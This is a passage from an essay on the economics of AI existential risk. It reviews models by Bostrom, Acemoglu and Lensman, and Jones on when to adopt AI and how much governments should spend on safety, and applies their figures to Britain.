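Earlier work on timing reached more cautious conclusions. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that taking risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 found that some pauses are worthwhile, which the original code had missed.

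Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Olle Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead* that he finds support for speeding up AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". At 58, Häggström has more to gain from a quick cure for ageing than most people. In online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A defender agreed that caring about one's children favours waiting longer, but said that caring about one's parents favours hurrying.

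### When waiting pays

Bostrom treats waiting as time for safety research. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), waiting instead gives society a chance to find out whether the technology is dangerous. The paper models an economy whose industries can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to cause serious harm. If it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

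In the paper's example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage each year is one to five times an industry's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is harmful, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

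When catastrophic risk is counted, better technology should spread more slowly, which seems odd. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a disaster is worse when growth is faster. The other is that with fast growth most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. Ministers who say that AI's huge potential is the reason to hurry are assuming that the harm would be small or reversible.

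They could be right, and the model allows for that. If the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some caution is still worthwhile. Quicker adoption can also be better if regulators can prevent misuse. The model assumes that society learns about the dangers of AI at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. If people learn about them mainly by using AI, as they have with chatbots so far, trying it early in a few industries may teach them more than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest this themselves, and stress that nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs.

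Firms will normally adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by industry, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the evidence improves. They cite the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act as an example of this approach. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* found that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That seems right for harms a company can afford to pay for, but liability can't work for extinction, and it works badly for any disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

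### How much should a government spend on safety?

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and considers how much to spend on making it safer. He starts by valuing an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head.

His baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction, faced once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A life is worth about 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after allowing for the ten years' wait. The removable risk is therefore worth:

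½ × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of income

Spending is worthwhile if this figure, multiplied by the ten years available and by the effectiveness of spending (½), is above 1. Here it is 3. Jones's full model implies that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the optimum in the model is 8.3 percent of GDP.

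Jones then ran the model 10 million times, varying the risk between 0 and 2 percent and the other uncertain inputs over wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1 percent, for example, the test figure would fall from 3 to 0.3, and he would recommend spending nothing.

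Britain officially values a life at about 54 times its GDP per head, compared with about 118 times in the United States. The Jones case closest to Britain's ratio values an American life at $5 million, and the optimal spending on reducing AI's existential risk in that case is 8.3 percent of GDP. For Britain that would be about £240 billion a year, almost the same as the average yearly gain in the IMF's best case.

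Nobody could usefully spend 8 or 16 percent of GDP on safety research. Most of the Covid "spending" Jones uses as a comparison was lost output, and most spending on that scale to reduce AI risk would probably also be output lost by slowing AI development. His weakest input is how much risk a given amount of money removes. He has no evidence for this and uses a range from almost none of the risk to almost all of it. His smaller conclusion, that spending 1 percent of GDP is usually justified, is easier to defend, though in Britain that would still be £29 billion a year.

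### Probabilities nobody knows

All these sums depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and the estimates are poor, even from researchers who build AI and know what it can do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. In the survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38 percent of computer scientists put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

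With a break-even probability, officials need only judge whether the true risk is above or below it. Jones's baseline of 1 percent over a decade is about 10 in 10,000 a year. That is above the break-even probability of 3 in 10,000 for a gain of £47 billion and below the 16 in 10,000 for £250 billion, so whether the gain outweighs the expected loss depends on which reading of the government's figure is right. If the risk is 1 in a million a year, the expected loss is only £156 million a year, and the gain is larger on either reading.

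*Radical Optionality* argues that under deep uncertainty, both optimists and pessimists should want governments to start building the capacity to act now, because waiting for certainty may leave no time to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of a very large and irreversible loss justifies a longer delay in adopting the technology, even if the expected damage is small.

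The British sum avoids a problem that worries critics of this kind of reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. The possible loss is finite, at £156 trillion, so a one in a billion chance of it amounts to an expected loss of £156,000. The same problem can arise with gains. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

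Tiny chances start to dominate when the sum includes everyone who might ever live. If Britain counted a thousand future residents for each present one, the break-even chance for £47 billion would fall from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10 million. A government could reasonably refuse to go that far, since nobody knows how many people there will be, and voters have never agreed to be outweighed by them. It would still have reason to take the risk seriously, because Jones's spending result of 15.8 percent of GDP counts only people alive now. Adding one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5 percent.

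Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gives future years more weight in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent (with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, because survivors can rebuild after a tenth of the population dies. Jones acknowledges this and says counting it could lower the acceptable risk.
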